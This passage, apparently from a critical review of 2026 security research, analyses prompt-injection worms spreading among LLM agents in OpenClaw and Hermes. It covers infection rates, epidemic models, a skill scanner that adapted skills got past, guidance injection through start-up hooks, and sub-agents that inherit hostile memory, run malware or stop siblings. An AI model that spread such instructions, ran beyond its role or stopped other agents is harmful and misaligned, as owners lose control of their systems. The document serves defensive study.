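The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026, testing each combination of five models, three routes and three tasks 50 times. Four of the models were among the ten that OpenClaw users chose most often on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. The fifth was NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

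A trial succeeded only if the infection passed all three stages. The researchers first looked for the infection in the victim's AGENTS.md. They then restarted the agent and searched the disk for traces of the task. Finally, they made a routine request in a new channel and checked whether the reply carried the infection. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded. The table gives the percentages by model.

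| Model | Wrote the infection to its file | Carried out the task | Passed the infection on | All three | All three at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96 | 89 | 95 | 84 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92 | 85 | 89 | 78 | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 61 | 63 | 56 | 48 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66 | 62 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65 | 48 | 55 | 40 | 22 |

A single message starts an infection, as the researchers say, but the attack was slower than that suggests. The infected agent could make three attempts, arguing with its target for up to eight turns in each. The last column shows how much the extra attempts helped.

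Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct messages and 51 per cent for web pages. Even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, 53 per cent of the attacks through skills succeeded. The experimenters had installed the malicious skill packages beforehand, so these figures apparently do not measure whether an agent would agree to install one.

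Success also seems to have depended on the attacker's task, although they claim it did not. In their own results, it averaged 69 per cent for collecting information and 57 per cent for fetching orders, a gap too large to be due to chance with 750 trials of each. When GLM-5 received the infection by direct message, the rates were 62 and 16 per cent, so at least some models do assess a task before carrying it out.

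The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the infection stayed in the file in all 90. Nothing in OpenClaw would remove it, so the trials tested only whether an agent would notice the text and correct its own file, and none did. The agents carried out the task again after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route.

In another 90 trials, the researchers let the worm spread along a chain of up to five agents. An infected agent passed it to the next one 96 per cent of the time through skills, 86 per cent through web pages and 74 per cent through direct messages. On average, the worm reached 4.8, 4.1 and 3.0 agents respectively. Both sets of follow-up trials seem to have used Minimax-M2.5, the researchers' default and the least resistant model, so more resistant models would probably stop the worm sooner.

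The researchers then adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a framework from Nous Research. It succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91 per cent for the same model and route under OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills for suspicious patterns before installing them, and the scanner blocked the original versions every time but let the adapted ones through. Hermes also reads the full text of a skill only when a conversation calls for it, so the infection could not proceed until a suitable topic came up. OpenClaw is therefore not the only framework at risk, but a framework's design can make infection harder.

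### Why an agent that blocks the task can still spread the worm

In the table, every model passed the infection on more often than it carried out the task. The gap was widest for Kimi-K2.5, which often wrote the infection to its file and then, after the restart, refused to run the command. This refusal protected the computer, so an owner who searched it for damage would find none, but both entries stayed in AGENTS.md. The rule that spreads the worm doesn't require the agent to run a command, only to reply in a shared channel, which is part of its ordinary work. The researchers call such agents asymptomatic carriers.

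Carriers matter more in an agent factory than in a group chat of equals. The Researcher has no command line, so it would fail at any task that requires one. But it could still include the infection in its report to the Planner, and if all four agents load the same AGENTS.md, one successful write to that file infects all of them.

### The arithmetic of an epidemic

To estimate how far the worm could spread, the researchers borrowed a model from epidemiology. Let k be the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts in each cycle of interaction, and s the share of contacts that end in infection. While almost every agent is still healthy, each infected agent produces k × s new infections per cycle. The researchers set k at 5 and took s from the trials:

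Minimax-M2.5: 5 × 0.84 = 4.2
Kimi-K2.5: 5 × 0.40 = 2.0

If nobody cleans any agent, one infected Minimax agent becomes 5.2 infected agents after one cycle (itself and 4.2 others) and about 27 after two. At that rate, the total would pass 40,000, the number of OpenClaw installations, during the seventh cycle, though in practice the spread would slow as fewer healthy agents remained. The model does not specify how long a cycle lasts, so this could take hours or months.

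Now suppose that owners clean a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle, and that a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. The researchers convert both figures to continuous rates, β = ln(1 + ks) for infection and δ = −ln(1 − γ) for cleaning. As the infected number I grows towards the total N, more and more contacts are with agents that already have the worm, and new infections per infected agent fall to β(1 − I/N). The outbreak levels off when this equals δ, so the share that remains infected is

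I/N = 1 − δ/β.

If owners clean half the infected agents each cycle, δ = ln 2 = 0.693. For Minimax, β = ln 5.2 = 1.649, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.693/1.649, or 58 per cent. For Kimi, β = ln 3 = 1.099, which gives 37 per cent. Cleaning half is not enough because one infected Minimax agent becomes 5.2 between rounds of cleaning, and removing half still leaves 2.6. The worm dies out only if (1 + ks)(1 − γ) is less than 1, which at this cleaning rate means fewer than one new infection per infected agent per cycle.

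The researchers conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent an outbreak across the whole population. To show how well this conclusion holds under different assumptions, the table below applies their formula to other values, all taken from their trials except the number of contacts. Each cell gives the share of the population that stays infected.

| Assumption | Minimax, 5% cleaned per cycle | Kimi, 5% cleaned | Minimax, 50% cleaned | Kimi, 50% cleaned |
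|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, 5 contacts | 97% | 95% | 58% | 37% |
| First attempts only, 5 contacts | 96% | 93% | 51% | 7% |
| 2 contacts | 95% | 91% | 30% | dies out |
| 1 contact | 92% | 85% | dies out | dies out |
| Rate of passing the worm on, 5 contacts | 97% | 96% | 60% | 48% |

The conclusion holds if owners are inattentive and clean only one infected agent in twenty, because most of the population then stays infected under every assumption in the table. If owners clean half, the outcome depends almost entirely on the number of contacts, which nobody has measured, so the conclusion is unproven.

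The last row corrects an error in the other direction. The published rates count only trials in which the agent also carried out the task, but carriers spread the worm without doing the task. The rate at which agents passed the worm on is the better input, and using it makes the outbreak somewhat worse.

The formula also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and meets the others at random. In a hypothetical large network, each orchestrator exchanges messages with three children per cycle and each child with one orchestrator, an average of 1.5 contacts. At the overall success rate of 63 per cent, this produces 0.95 new infections per cycle, so the formula predicts that the worm dies out when owners clean half the infected agents. But an infected orchestrator infects 1.89 children, and each of these infects 0.63 orchestrators, resulting in 1.19 infected orchestrators after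 two steps. The worm survives because it keeps passing through the agents with the most contacts.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point with synthetic numbers for two classes of agent. The infection would die out within either class alone, but contact between the classes makes it grow by a factor of 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents from outside and controlling what they can store reduces the factor to 0.381. Uneven contact can also help defenders, because the worm can't reach agents that share no channel with strangers, although the formula counts them as exposed.

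Two further assumptions probably make the published curves too pessimistic. One is that an agent becomes vulnerable again after its owner finds the worm, though the owner may also protect the file. The other is that the worm would spread through real messaging services as it did in the trials, where all the agents ran on one computer and a relay stood in for those services. The researchers acknowledge that in a real channel other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice a strange request to edit a file, and some services would cut or filter the text. They expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the laboratory.

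### Written warnings and enforced limits

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the agent's own files. The researchers collected warnings that OpenClaw users had published and tested three levels of warning on four models (all but Nemotron), with 180 trials per level. Without a warning, 65 per cent of attacks on these models succeeded. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55 per cent, and a rule that outside content is data, not instructions, to 53 per cent. The strongest warning, which named the configuration files and forbade changes to them at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37 per cent.

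Attacks through skills succeeded more often against the second level than the first (75 per cent compared with 65). The researchers attribute this to how models weigh competing instructions in one file, but each figure rests on only 60 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Their explanation fits the failures of the strongest warning better. In those cases, the model had usually read both the warning and the infection in the same file and followed the infection, which gave more concrete steps.

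OpenClaw also has controls that apply regardless of what the model decides. One of them limits or completely blocks the commands an agent may run. With this control on, no agent carried out the attacker's task, and the overall success rate fell to zero. But 75 per cent of agents still wrote the infection to their files, down from 79, and 70 per cent still passed it on, down from 76. Agents edit files through a separate tool that the control does not cover. An operator who looked only at the overall success rate would miss that most agents still carried and spread the infection.

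OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs all of the agent's tool actions in a temporary container, reduced the success rate of all three stages to zero. The agent can still agree to edit AGENTS.md, but it edits a copy that disappears when the session ends. This result follows from the sandbox's design and does not depend on which model the agent uses, so the small number of trials matters little.

The researchers checked for spread only in a new session, so they would have missed an agent that repeated the infection within the running conversation, as Lee and Tiwari's self-copying prompts did. The sandbox also discards changes that the owner wanted along with the attacker's. An agent that cannot rewrite its own files loses the ability to improve its own instructions, which is part of OpenClaw's appeal.

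Few people seem to use the sandbox. In April 2026 the researchers collected the 104 OpenClaw settings files they could find on GitHub, of which 82 remained after they removed duplicates and unreadable files. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox, three limited the agent's commands, and 51 required a password or similar check on who could connect to the agent. Such a check is sensible but useless against this worm, which arrives through a conversation the agent has already joined.

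The survey is weaker evidence about real use than those numbers suggest. Of the 104 files, 49 were templates, 36 were backups and only 14 belonged to active deployments. None of those 14 used a sandbox, but the true share of active deployments that do could still be as high as 23 per cent, by the method the researchers use for the backups. People who publish their settings may also be less careful than those who don't. And a settings file would not show whether the owner had made AGENTS.md read-only through the operating system, which would also stop the worm from writing to it.

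The researchers also examined 393 published SOUL.md templates and found that 55 per cent contained no security advice. They report that fewer than five included the strongest kind of warning and that none protected the configuration files from other agents. Inconvenience explains some of the neglect. The researchers found 14 complaints about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, and went back to an older version. The researchers recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, so that owners who find it a nuisance must choose to turn it off.

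### Guidance that a skill supplies at start-up

AgentWorm must get an agent to edit a file. A skill can skip this step because OpenClaw lets it register a hook, which is code that runs at a set moment. A start-up hook can add documents to the agent's context before the user types anything. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, Liu and colleagues found 134 popular skills that use hooks of some kind. The highest-rated of these had 221,000 downloads.

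They used the start-up hook for an attack they call guidance injection. The added document presents a harmful action as normal good practice, without giving any orders, and the agent applies this when a later request is vague. For example, a document might describe a project's version history as clutter that can be deleted. When the developer asks the agent weeks later to free some disk space, the agent deletes the history. The document and the request each look harmless, so a reviewer who reads only the skill may see nothing wrong.

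Liu and colleagues wrote 26 such skills and tested each with two ordinary requests on six models, for a total of 312 runs. In their abstract and conclusion, they report that the attacks succeeded in 16.0 to 64.2 per cent of cases. In their list of contributions, however, they report 78 requests and success rates of up to 89 per cent, perhaps from a different version of the experiment. With 52 runs per model, no whole number of successes gives 16.0 or 64.2 per cent, so these figures are probably averages over categories of attack.

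The range also mixes very different harms. Only ten of the skills were designed to make the agent do something dangerous. Eight were designed to make it give bad advice, and another eight to insert advertisements or similar content into its answers. Some of the attacks might also have succeeded without the skills. Liu and colleagues ran the requests without any added guidance on one model, DeepSeek-V3. It never misbehaved in three of six categories, but attacks meant to leave a lasting foothold on the computer succeeded 50 per cent of the time. They call this a clean baseline, which overstates the result. DeepSeek was also the most vulnerable model with the guidance in place, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most resistant.

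The detection results are more worrying. A scanner that searches for suspicious patterns flagged one of the 26 skills, the open-source tool LLM Guard flagged none, and a classifier that used Claude to judge the evidence flagged one. Liu and colleagues had refined each skill until an AI reviewer passed it, which partly explains the low rates, but a real attacker could do the same.

AgentWorm and guidance injection need different remedies. Discarding the agent's own edits would not stop guidance injection, because the hook supplies the false guidance again at every start. A sandbox, which Liu and colleagues assumed was absent, would still limit what the misled agent can reach. They suggest letting skills supply only structured facts, such as tool names and allowed actions, and keeping the skills' free text away from the model. This would close this route of attack, but skills would lose much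 of what makes them useful.

### Malware that brings its own model

News reports in 2026 also used the term "AI worm" for malicious software that uses a language model to break into computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* separates executable malware from self-copying prompts and from implants in an agent's settings, because the three can do the same damage but leave different evidence and need different defences. AgentWorm, by contrast, is text that the victim's agent obeys. It spreads only among people who already run agents, uses the victim's model and permissions, and does not exploit any flaw in ordinary software.

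Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto built the other kind of worm, which they describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It runs a freely available model on the computers it takes over, and infected machines too weak to run the model send their prompts to one that can. The worm examines each target and works out a way to break into it, whereas older worms such as WannaCry (2017) carried a fixed set of break-in methods, and patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop them.

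In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines (70 per cent) and copied itself to 20.4. The paper's figure of 73.8 per cent appears to be 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified. The experimenters gave every machine a common weakness, so the result measures what the worm can do with weak targets, not how many it would find. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws made public after the model's training ended.

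Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, told AFP that such a worm can use misconfigurations and reused passwords as well as software bugs, but that a person still has to launch it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the interview.

Zhou and Freeman's report for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), examines whether cheap household devices could host a worm of this kind. It estimates that small models may be months away from copying themselves between such devices. A model with 9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) set up a working language model on eight of nine types of hardware. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication process.

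Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that nothing in these tests copied itself in the full sense. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each simulated device it reached. The experimenters had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other freely available model in the test completed the process without GLM-5.2's help.

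Slow hardware is another obstacle. Fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Zhou and Freeman call their estimate of the spread rough because it rests on one kind of device and one past network of hijacked machines. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois notes in the same article that nobody has independently verified the work.

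## Spring 2026: what a new agent inherits from its creator

AgentWorm has to persuade each agent it infects. An attacker can skip that step if an infected agent creates other agents and copies its memory into them, because each child then holds the hostile text before it starts its first task. In May 2026, Cai and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic analysis of this route. They assume an attacker already controls one agent and ask how far the attacker can get from there. They present a formal model, three rules that a framework should enforce, and four demonstrations in which OpenClaw failed to enforce them.

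### A tree of agents and three rules

The formal model describes an agent factory as a tree. The main agent, written a₀, is at the root, and the set E contains the pair (a, b) whenever a is the parent of b. Every agent except a₀ has exactly one parent. Creating a child b fixes four things:

- its role, ρ(b), such as retrieval or verification (a table τ lists the tools, skills and outside services that each role may use);
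- its capabilities, κ(b), which can include the rights to create agents, stop them, give them tasks and talk to the user;
- its memory mode, under which it inherits all of the parent's memory, a selected part, or none;
- its lifetime, which is either a single task or indefinite.

In the example company, the Planner is a₀. The Deployer has the role of publisher, and τ lists only the web server for that role. The Deployer has no right to create or stop agents, inherits only the finished comparison, and shuts down after publishing it.

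Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, rules that must hold at every moment while the system runs.

1. An agent may stop another only if it has the right to stop agents and is either the other's parent or the root: Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀).
2. A child's memory, m(b), may contain no more than its mode allows. If b inherits everything from its parent a, then m(b) ⊆ m(a). If it inherits a part, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part of m(a) that the parent selected. If it inherits nothing, m(b) ⊆ ∅.
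3. A child may use only the resources that its role permits: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)).

The memory rule must be meant to cover only what passes from the parent's memory at creation, because read literally it would stop a child that inherits nothing from remembering even its own task. The rule also permits full copying if the parent asks for it, so a Planner that deliberately gives the Deployer its whole memory breaks no rule, even if that memory contains a stranger's instruction. The resource rule likewise depends on which role the parent chose. Checking the invariants can therefore reveal that a framework ignores a child's settings, but not that the settings are bad.

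The tree also cannot represent a file that several agents load. If the company's four agents share one AGENTS.md, an edit by the Researcher configures the Planner, even though the tree only allows the Planner to influence the Researcher.

### How one planted text reaches every descendant

When an OpenClaw agent created a child, the framework loaded AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools, and added the parent's login profiles to the child's own. Cai and colleagues report that in practice the child received the parent's complete state, including the chat history.

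Other systems copy memory too. *Agentic sessions grow through reuse and branching*, a page by the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes starting a sub-agent either with a copy of the parent's context or from scratch. *Quine* (2026) describes a research system that runs agents as ordinary Unix processes and gives every child its own task along with the parent's context history. Copying is convenient because a child that has the whole conversation needs less explanation. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* advises copying context sparingly, for work that depends on the current conversation or earlier results.

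Full copying means that m(b) = m(a) when agent a creates agent b. This spreads an attack because if m(a) contains the attacker's text ε, m(b) will contain it too.

1. The attacker gets ε into the memory of the main agent, so ε ∈ m(a₀).
2. The main agent creates b. Since m(b) is a copy of m(a₀), ε ∈ m(b).
3. When b creates c, the same step gives ε ∈ m(c), and so on for each later generation.

A finite chain of creations connects the root to every descendant, so ε reaches all of them. Cai and colleagues state this result without a condition on time, but it holds only for agents created after ε arrived. Suppose the Planner copies its full memory into each child. It creates the Researcher first, with a clean memory. The Researcher then reads a supplier's page, and its report carries ε into the Planner's memory. When the Planner creates the Mailer and the Deployer, both start with ε. If the Planner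 had created them before reading the report, they would have started clean, although it could still have sent them ε in a later message.

A child agent that starts from a fixed prompt for one task is better protected. Cai and colleagues note that it receives ε only if its prompt includes the passage containing ε. But a passage included this way gains the authority of the child's instructions.

In their demonstration, Cai and colleagues told the main agent to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a child called history-jokester, whose only task was to tell jokes about history. They changed the file's contents and sent the child a message containing "popcorn". The child read the file and reported the new contents, although nobody had told it about the word or the file.

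The test shows that a rule meant for one agent governed another with an unrelated job. Cai and colleagues conclude that the inheritance is "live", but a copy of the rule made at creation would explain the result equally well. The child's rule was to read a file, and reading a file from disk returns its latest contents. Their own argument about outdated copies also depends on the memory being a snapshot.

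The experiment provides less evidence about attacks, because the experimenters set the rule themselves, as the user, and the rule was harmless, so the child had no reason to ignore it. Full copying would also pass each child a hostile instruction that the parent had picked up from a web page, but the child's language model might refuse to follow it.

In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, children did not receive the tool for creating agents by default, so "every descendant" meant only the main agent's direct children unless the operator had allowed further generations. By September 2026, OpenClaw allowed five generations by default, with up to five active children for each parent, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. A full tree would contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. OpenClaw also lets at most eight children run at once, but this limit applies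 to each parent separately, according to *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, so it does not reduce the total. Few tasks would need thousands of agents, but a single copied instruction can now spread much further down the tree than it could in March.

### Why cleaning the parent does not clean its children

Parent and child usually run at the same time, and after the moment of creation, t₀, nothing keeps their memories in step. Suppose the owner finds ε in the Planner's memory at a later time t₁ and deletes it. The deletion changes m(Planner). The Mailer's memory is still the copy from t₀, so

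ε ∉ m(Planner) at t₁, but ε ∈ m(Mailer).

The Mailer can keep acting on ε until it shuts down. Even without an attacker, it can keep using an outdated price list if the owner corrects the list after the Planner has created the Mailer.

Children report to their parent, so a child that still has ε can put it back into a parent the owner has just cleaned. The owner should therefore stop the children first, then clean the parent, and only then let it create new children.

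Corrections are also hard to deliver because of how OpenClaw stores information. Cai and colleagues found that the language model decides whether to leave something in the chat history or write it to a database or a memory file. A child agent can't see a correction that stays in its parent's chat history. Clearing an agent's context may not remove ε either. An agent in *Quine* can wipe its working memory and continue the same task, but it keeps the notes it saved in its environment variables, including ε if it was saved there.

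The demonstration of this weakness instead tests a race condition between two programs using the same file. The main agent had to check that a shared file contained the word SAFE and, if so, record the file as verified. Meanwhile, a child overwrote the file with COMPROMISED. The main agent recorded the file as safe, and neither agent learned what the other had done. Such problems are much older than language models, and this one would also occur between agents that had inherited nothing from each other. Cai and colleagues exclude race conditions from their formal model.

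They did not demonstrate the case their argument is about, in which text is deleted from a parent agent but its child still acts on it. A copy survives when the original is deleted, so showing that the child keeps its copy hardly needs an experiment. An experiment would be useful for measuring how often the child acts on that copy.

OpenClaw handles the problem by stopping the children. By September 2026, a full reset of a conversation cancelled its unfinished children. If any cancellation failed, OpenClaw reported the failure before clearing the conversation, so the owner could try again. This is the right order, but a reset also discards the parent's useful memory. OpenClaw also preserves the children's transcripts, so a child that has finished one job and is waiting in a chat thread for the next would apparently keep its copy of ε.

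Some permissions go out of date in the same way, by design. An OpenClaw owner can vary an agent's tools according to who sent the message, and a child agent keeps the policy that applied when it was created. If the owner then tightens the policy, the child continues under the old one until somebody sends it a new message from outside. Changes to the general restrictions and the sandbox take effect immediately.

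### Tools beyond the role, and a child that stops its sibling

In the version tested, a child received every tool that OpenClaw offered to agents, except four for managing sessions. The child's tools included file access, a browser, all installed plugins and the command line, which Cai and colleagues had switched on. The framework assigned these tools regardless of the child's purpose, so history-jokester could run programs.

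To demonstrate this, they placed a malicious program on the computer and created a child whose starting prompt was unrelated to running commands. They then told the child to make the program executable, run it, and register it to start at login. The child did all three, and after the next restart and login the program ran again without the agent. Stopping a child does not undo such a change, so limiting the child's lifetime would have given the owner little protection.

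OpenClaw never intervened, which is what the experiment was meant to show. But the experimenters typed the orders themselves and had to work around the language model vendor's safeguards. An outsider would have had to get the same orders to the child agent through a web page or an inherited memory, and would also have had to get past those safeguards.

In the experiment on the last weakness, the main agent created two child agents. BTC Reporter kept a session open and reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour. BTC Tracker updated the price every ten seconds for an hour. The experimenters told the Reporter in ordinary language to stop the Tracker. It found the running Tracker and stopped it, although under the invariant only the main agent had the right to do so.

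Cai and colleagues expect an owner to notice such an attack because a running task ends suddenly. That is true of a price tracker, but an agent that checks other agents' work and reports only when it finds a fault is silent on most days, so its owner might not notice for weeks that it has stopped.

They attribute the stop to the Reporter's reasoning rather than to a separate command. But some software must have carried out the stop, and they do not identify it. The omission matters because OpenClaw had just closed one way to stop an agent. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, covers versions up to 2026.3.8. A sandboxed child in those versions could stop a sibling, or give it new orders that the sibling carried out with its own, broader set of tools, because OpenClaw checked these requests against the parent's authority instead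 of the child's. Version 2026.3.11 limited each agent's control to its own descendants. The entry rates the flaw at 8.8 out of 10.

Cai and colleagues tested "Version 3.13", presumably 2026.3.13, which should have included the repair. The repair may have missed child agents that keep a session open, or the Reporter may have stopped the Tracker through the command line, which a rule about controlling agents does not cover. In the second case, the owner would have to remove command-line access or run each agent under a separate user account.

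### Other language models and other frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with language models from five more vendors (MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex) and found the same weaknesses in all five. Cai and colleagues don't report the number of attempts for any demonstration, so readers can't distinguish a model that complied once in twenty attempts from one that always complied. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

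The experimenters conclude that changing the language model brings no meaningful improvement in security. This is true of copying, because the framework copies the memory before the child's model runs. But the choice of model can affect what the child then does with a hostile instruction. Models differed widely in the AgentWorm trials, where MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were the two least resistant. The experiments here also did little to test whether a model can recognise an attack, because the experimenters gave most of their orders openly, as users.

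Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, create children only for single tasks, so neither has an equivalent of the Reporter, a child with an open session that can receive an order to stop its sibling. Their children start with a prompt for their role instead of a copy of the parent's conversation, so injected text reaches them only if the parent puts it in that prompt. Corrections still do not reach a child that is already running.

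Neither framework ties tools to roles, but Cai and colleagues found this gap harder to exploit than in OpenClaw. Child agents have fewer ways to interact with the outside world, and Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain critical words. Cai and colleagues object that these prompts leave the decision to users who may not understand it, and protect the operating system better than the agent's own files.

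They attribute the better results to missing features, not to security design, and warn that each new feature could bring the weaknesses back. Hermes has since gained some of these features, along with checks. According to Nous Research's *Subagent lifecycle API* (July 2026), whoever launches a child names its sets of tools at launch and receives a handle, a token that identifies the child. Software needs the handle to cancel the child or send it new guidance. A forged handle gives no access, and a handle from another parent's session cannot steer the child. The handle resembles the tokens that Hardy proposed for the compiler in 1988. Nous Research also states that closing a child ends the processes it started and leaves those of its parent and siblings running. These are the developer's descriptions, not test results, but they suggest that a framework can add control over running children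 without giving siblings control over one another.

### The proposed repairs

Cai and colleagues propose three repairs: a registry of what each child agent may do, a filter on inherited memory, and a log of corrections. They explain how the repairs would have prevented the result of each demonstration, but they did not build them. There are therefore no figures for how many attacks the repairs would stop, how much legitimate work they would block, or how much they would slow the agents down.

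When a parent creates a child, the framework records in a central registry the child's capabilities and the resources that belong to its role. A checkpoint then compares every request from the child with this record and blocks anything not listed. The record cannot change after creation, so no later prompt can widen it. A parent also cannot grant anything it lacks itself. In the demonstration with the malicious program, the child's record would not have listed the ability to run programs, so the checkpoint would have blocked the first step.

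Cai and colleagues state as a theorem that under the registry Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)). This follows almost directly from the rule that the checkpoint refuses everything else, provided that every action passes through the checkpoint. The theorem does not guarantee that ρ(b) is the right role. Every check would still succeed if a hijacked Planner created a second Deployer, with exactly the permissions of a Deployer, and told it to publish the attacker's page.

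The rule that an agent cannot grant powers it lacks also has a drawback. To create the Mailer and the Deployer, the Planner must have access to the company's email and web server, although it needs neither to divide up the task. The rule stops agents from having more powers than their creators, but it does so by concentrating powers at the top of the tree, in the agent that reads everyone's reports.

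OpenClaw ran into this conflict and made an exception. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* describes an intake agent that may not run commands or edit files but can hand programming work to a separate coding agent that may. Only the operator can set this up, by naming the coding agent, and the coding agent cannot pass the exception on to a third agent. If the operator withdraws the exception, OpenClaw refuses further actions that depend on it but does not undo actions that have already begun. The intake agent remains harmless by itself, but it can still send the coding agent a task that a stranger wrote, so the operator has to trust the coding agent to recognise such tasks.

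A fixed record prevents a child from gaining permissions, but it also prevents an owner who has become suspicious from removing some, so the owner can only stop the child. The right to stop agents is also hard to put in a fixed record. Cai and colleagues would record this right for particular targets, which must be the agent's own children, but the framework writes the record before the agent has any children and cannot change it afterwards. The framework would have to record a general right to stop agents and look up the family tree at each request, which Cai and colleagues seem to intend in another part of their description.

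When a child agent tries to stop a sibling, the framework would suspend the request and ask their common parent for approval. That protects the Tracker if the Reporter is the only compromised agent. But if the Reporter inherited its hostile instruction from the parent, the parent may well approve the request.

The memory filter requires the framework to divide the parent's memory into segments and to label each with a level of sensitivity, for example public, task-local or privileged. Each role has a clearance, and the child receives only the segments at or below it:

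m(b) = { s ∈ m(a) : label(s) ≤ clearance(ρ(b)) }.

In the popcorn test, Cai and colleagues assume that the rule about the file would be labelled task-local and that telling jokes would need a lower clearance, so the child would never receive the rule. They leave the correct labelling of segments to future work.

Even with correct labels, the filter would not stop the attack it is meant for. The levels measure how secret a text is, and an attacker's text usually comes from a public source. A supplier's price list is public, so the filter passes it to every child, along with any instruction hidden in it. The filter would still keep the company's confidential terms away from the Researcher. To keep ε away from the Deployer, the labels would also have to record who wrote each segment, as CaMeL, a defence for single agents, tracks where data came from.

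The log of corrections is a list, visible to the parent and all its children, to which the parent adds an entry whenever it updates or revokes a segment of memory. Before a child acts on an item c that it inherited at t₀, it checks whether the item is still valid:

valid(c) ⇔ the log has no entry ⟨revoke, segment of c, t⟩ with t > t₀.

As written, the formula would not have helped in the shared-file demonstration, because it checks only for revocations. The child overwrote the file, which the log would record as an update. Including updates would be an easy change.

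Other difficulties are harder to remove. Somebody must notice ε before anyone can revoke it. The child must then consult the log, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how the child responds may depend on its language model. They suggest a stronger version in which the framework checks the log and blocks any action based on an outdated segment. But the framework would have to trace each action to the segment it was based on. In Naik and colleagues' experiment, a child paraphrased the planted instruction before it reached the orchestrator, and revoking the original segment might not cover the paraphrase. And since the parent controls the log, a hijacked Planner could revoke a genuine warning.

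The registry is the most useful of the three repairs because it does not depend on a language model's judgement and would work even if ε reached every child. An operator would have to define the roles first, and the parent would then choose among them.

### Limits that children failed to inherit

A child agent should automatically inherit its parent's restrictions, but not its memory. Several advisories about OpenClaw from the same spring concern children that escaped limits on their parents. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) describes how a sandboxed agent could create a child that ran outside the sandbox before version 2026.3.1. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), until version 2026.4.22 restricted children could create sessions of outside agent programs that did not inherit the limits on tree depth, number of children or which agents they could control. OSV rates the sandbox flaw as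 high severity and the later one as low.

Two further flaws let a child agent reach other agents. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026) reports that children could send messages to other child sessions beyond their permitted scope. GitLab's *GHSA-hh43-q692-2xmq* (2026) describes a flaw that let a sandboxed child read or change the saved settings of its parent or a sibling, including the choice of language model. An attacker could use this to switch a well-protected agent to a model that is easier to mislead.

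Cai and colleagues' invariants do not cover the sandbox flaw, because their formal model has no term for confinement. A fourth rule could close the gap. It is an illustration and does not come from their paper. If L(a) is the set of restrictions on agent a, then for every parent a and child b,

L(a) ⊆ L(b).

One possible rule is that a child agent can have more restrictions than its parent but never fewer. OpenClaw now enforces this for sandboxes. Its *Thread-bound sub-agent sessions* states that a sandboxed agent's request to create an unsandboxed child fails. OpenClaw's arrangement for the intake agent and the coding agent would break the rule, which suggests that a practical version needs exceptions that only an operator can make.

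Cai and colleagues reported their findings to the frameworks' maintainers before publishing. OpenClaw's documentation from September and October 2026 addresses several of the same problems, though it is unclear whether their report prompted any of the changes. The table compares the findings with the documentation.

| Weakness | What Cai and colleagues found | OpenClaw's documented behaviour in autumn 2026 |
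|---|---|---|
| Inherited memory | The child received the parent's whole session | Ordinary children start with a clean conversation, but children with their own chat thread receive a copy by default |
| Tools beyond the role | Everything except four session tools | The parent's restrictions apply, and every child loses a fixed list of tools, which does not include the command line |
| Outdated copies | No correction reached a running child | A full reset cancels unfinished children |
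| Stopping a sibling | One child stopped another on request | A child can cancel only work in its own part of the tree |

The first row may exaggerate the change. The spring documentation already listed keeping children "isolated by default" among OpenClaw's goals, so Cai and colleagues' general statement about copying may have been too broad even then. They tested on Discord and kept talking to the children after creating them, which resembles what OpenClaw calls a thread-bound child. Such a child gets its own thread on Discord or Matrix, and later messages in that thread go to the same child. Thread-bound children still receive a copy of the parent's conversation by default, so the popcorn test might well succeed on a current version. If the parent's conversation is too long to copy, OpenClaw starts the child without it and reports that it did.

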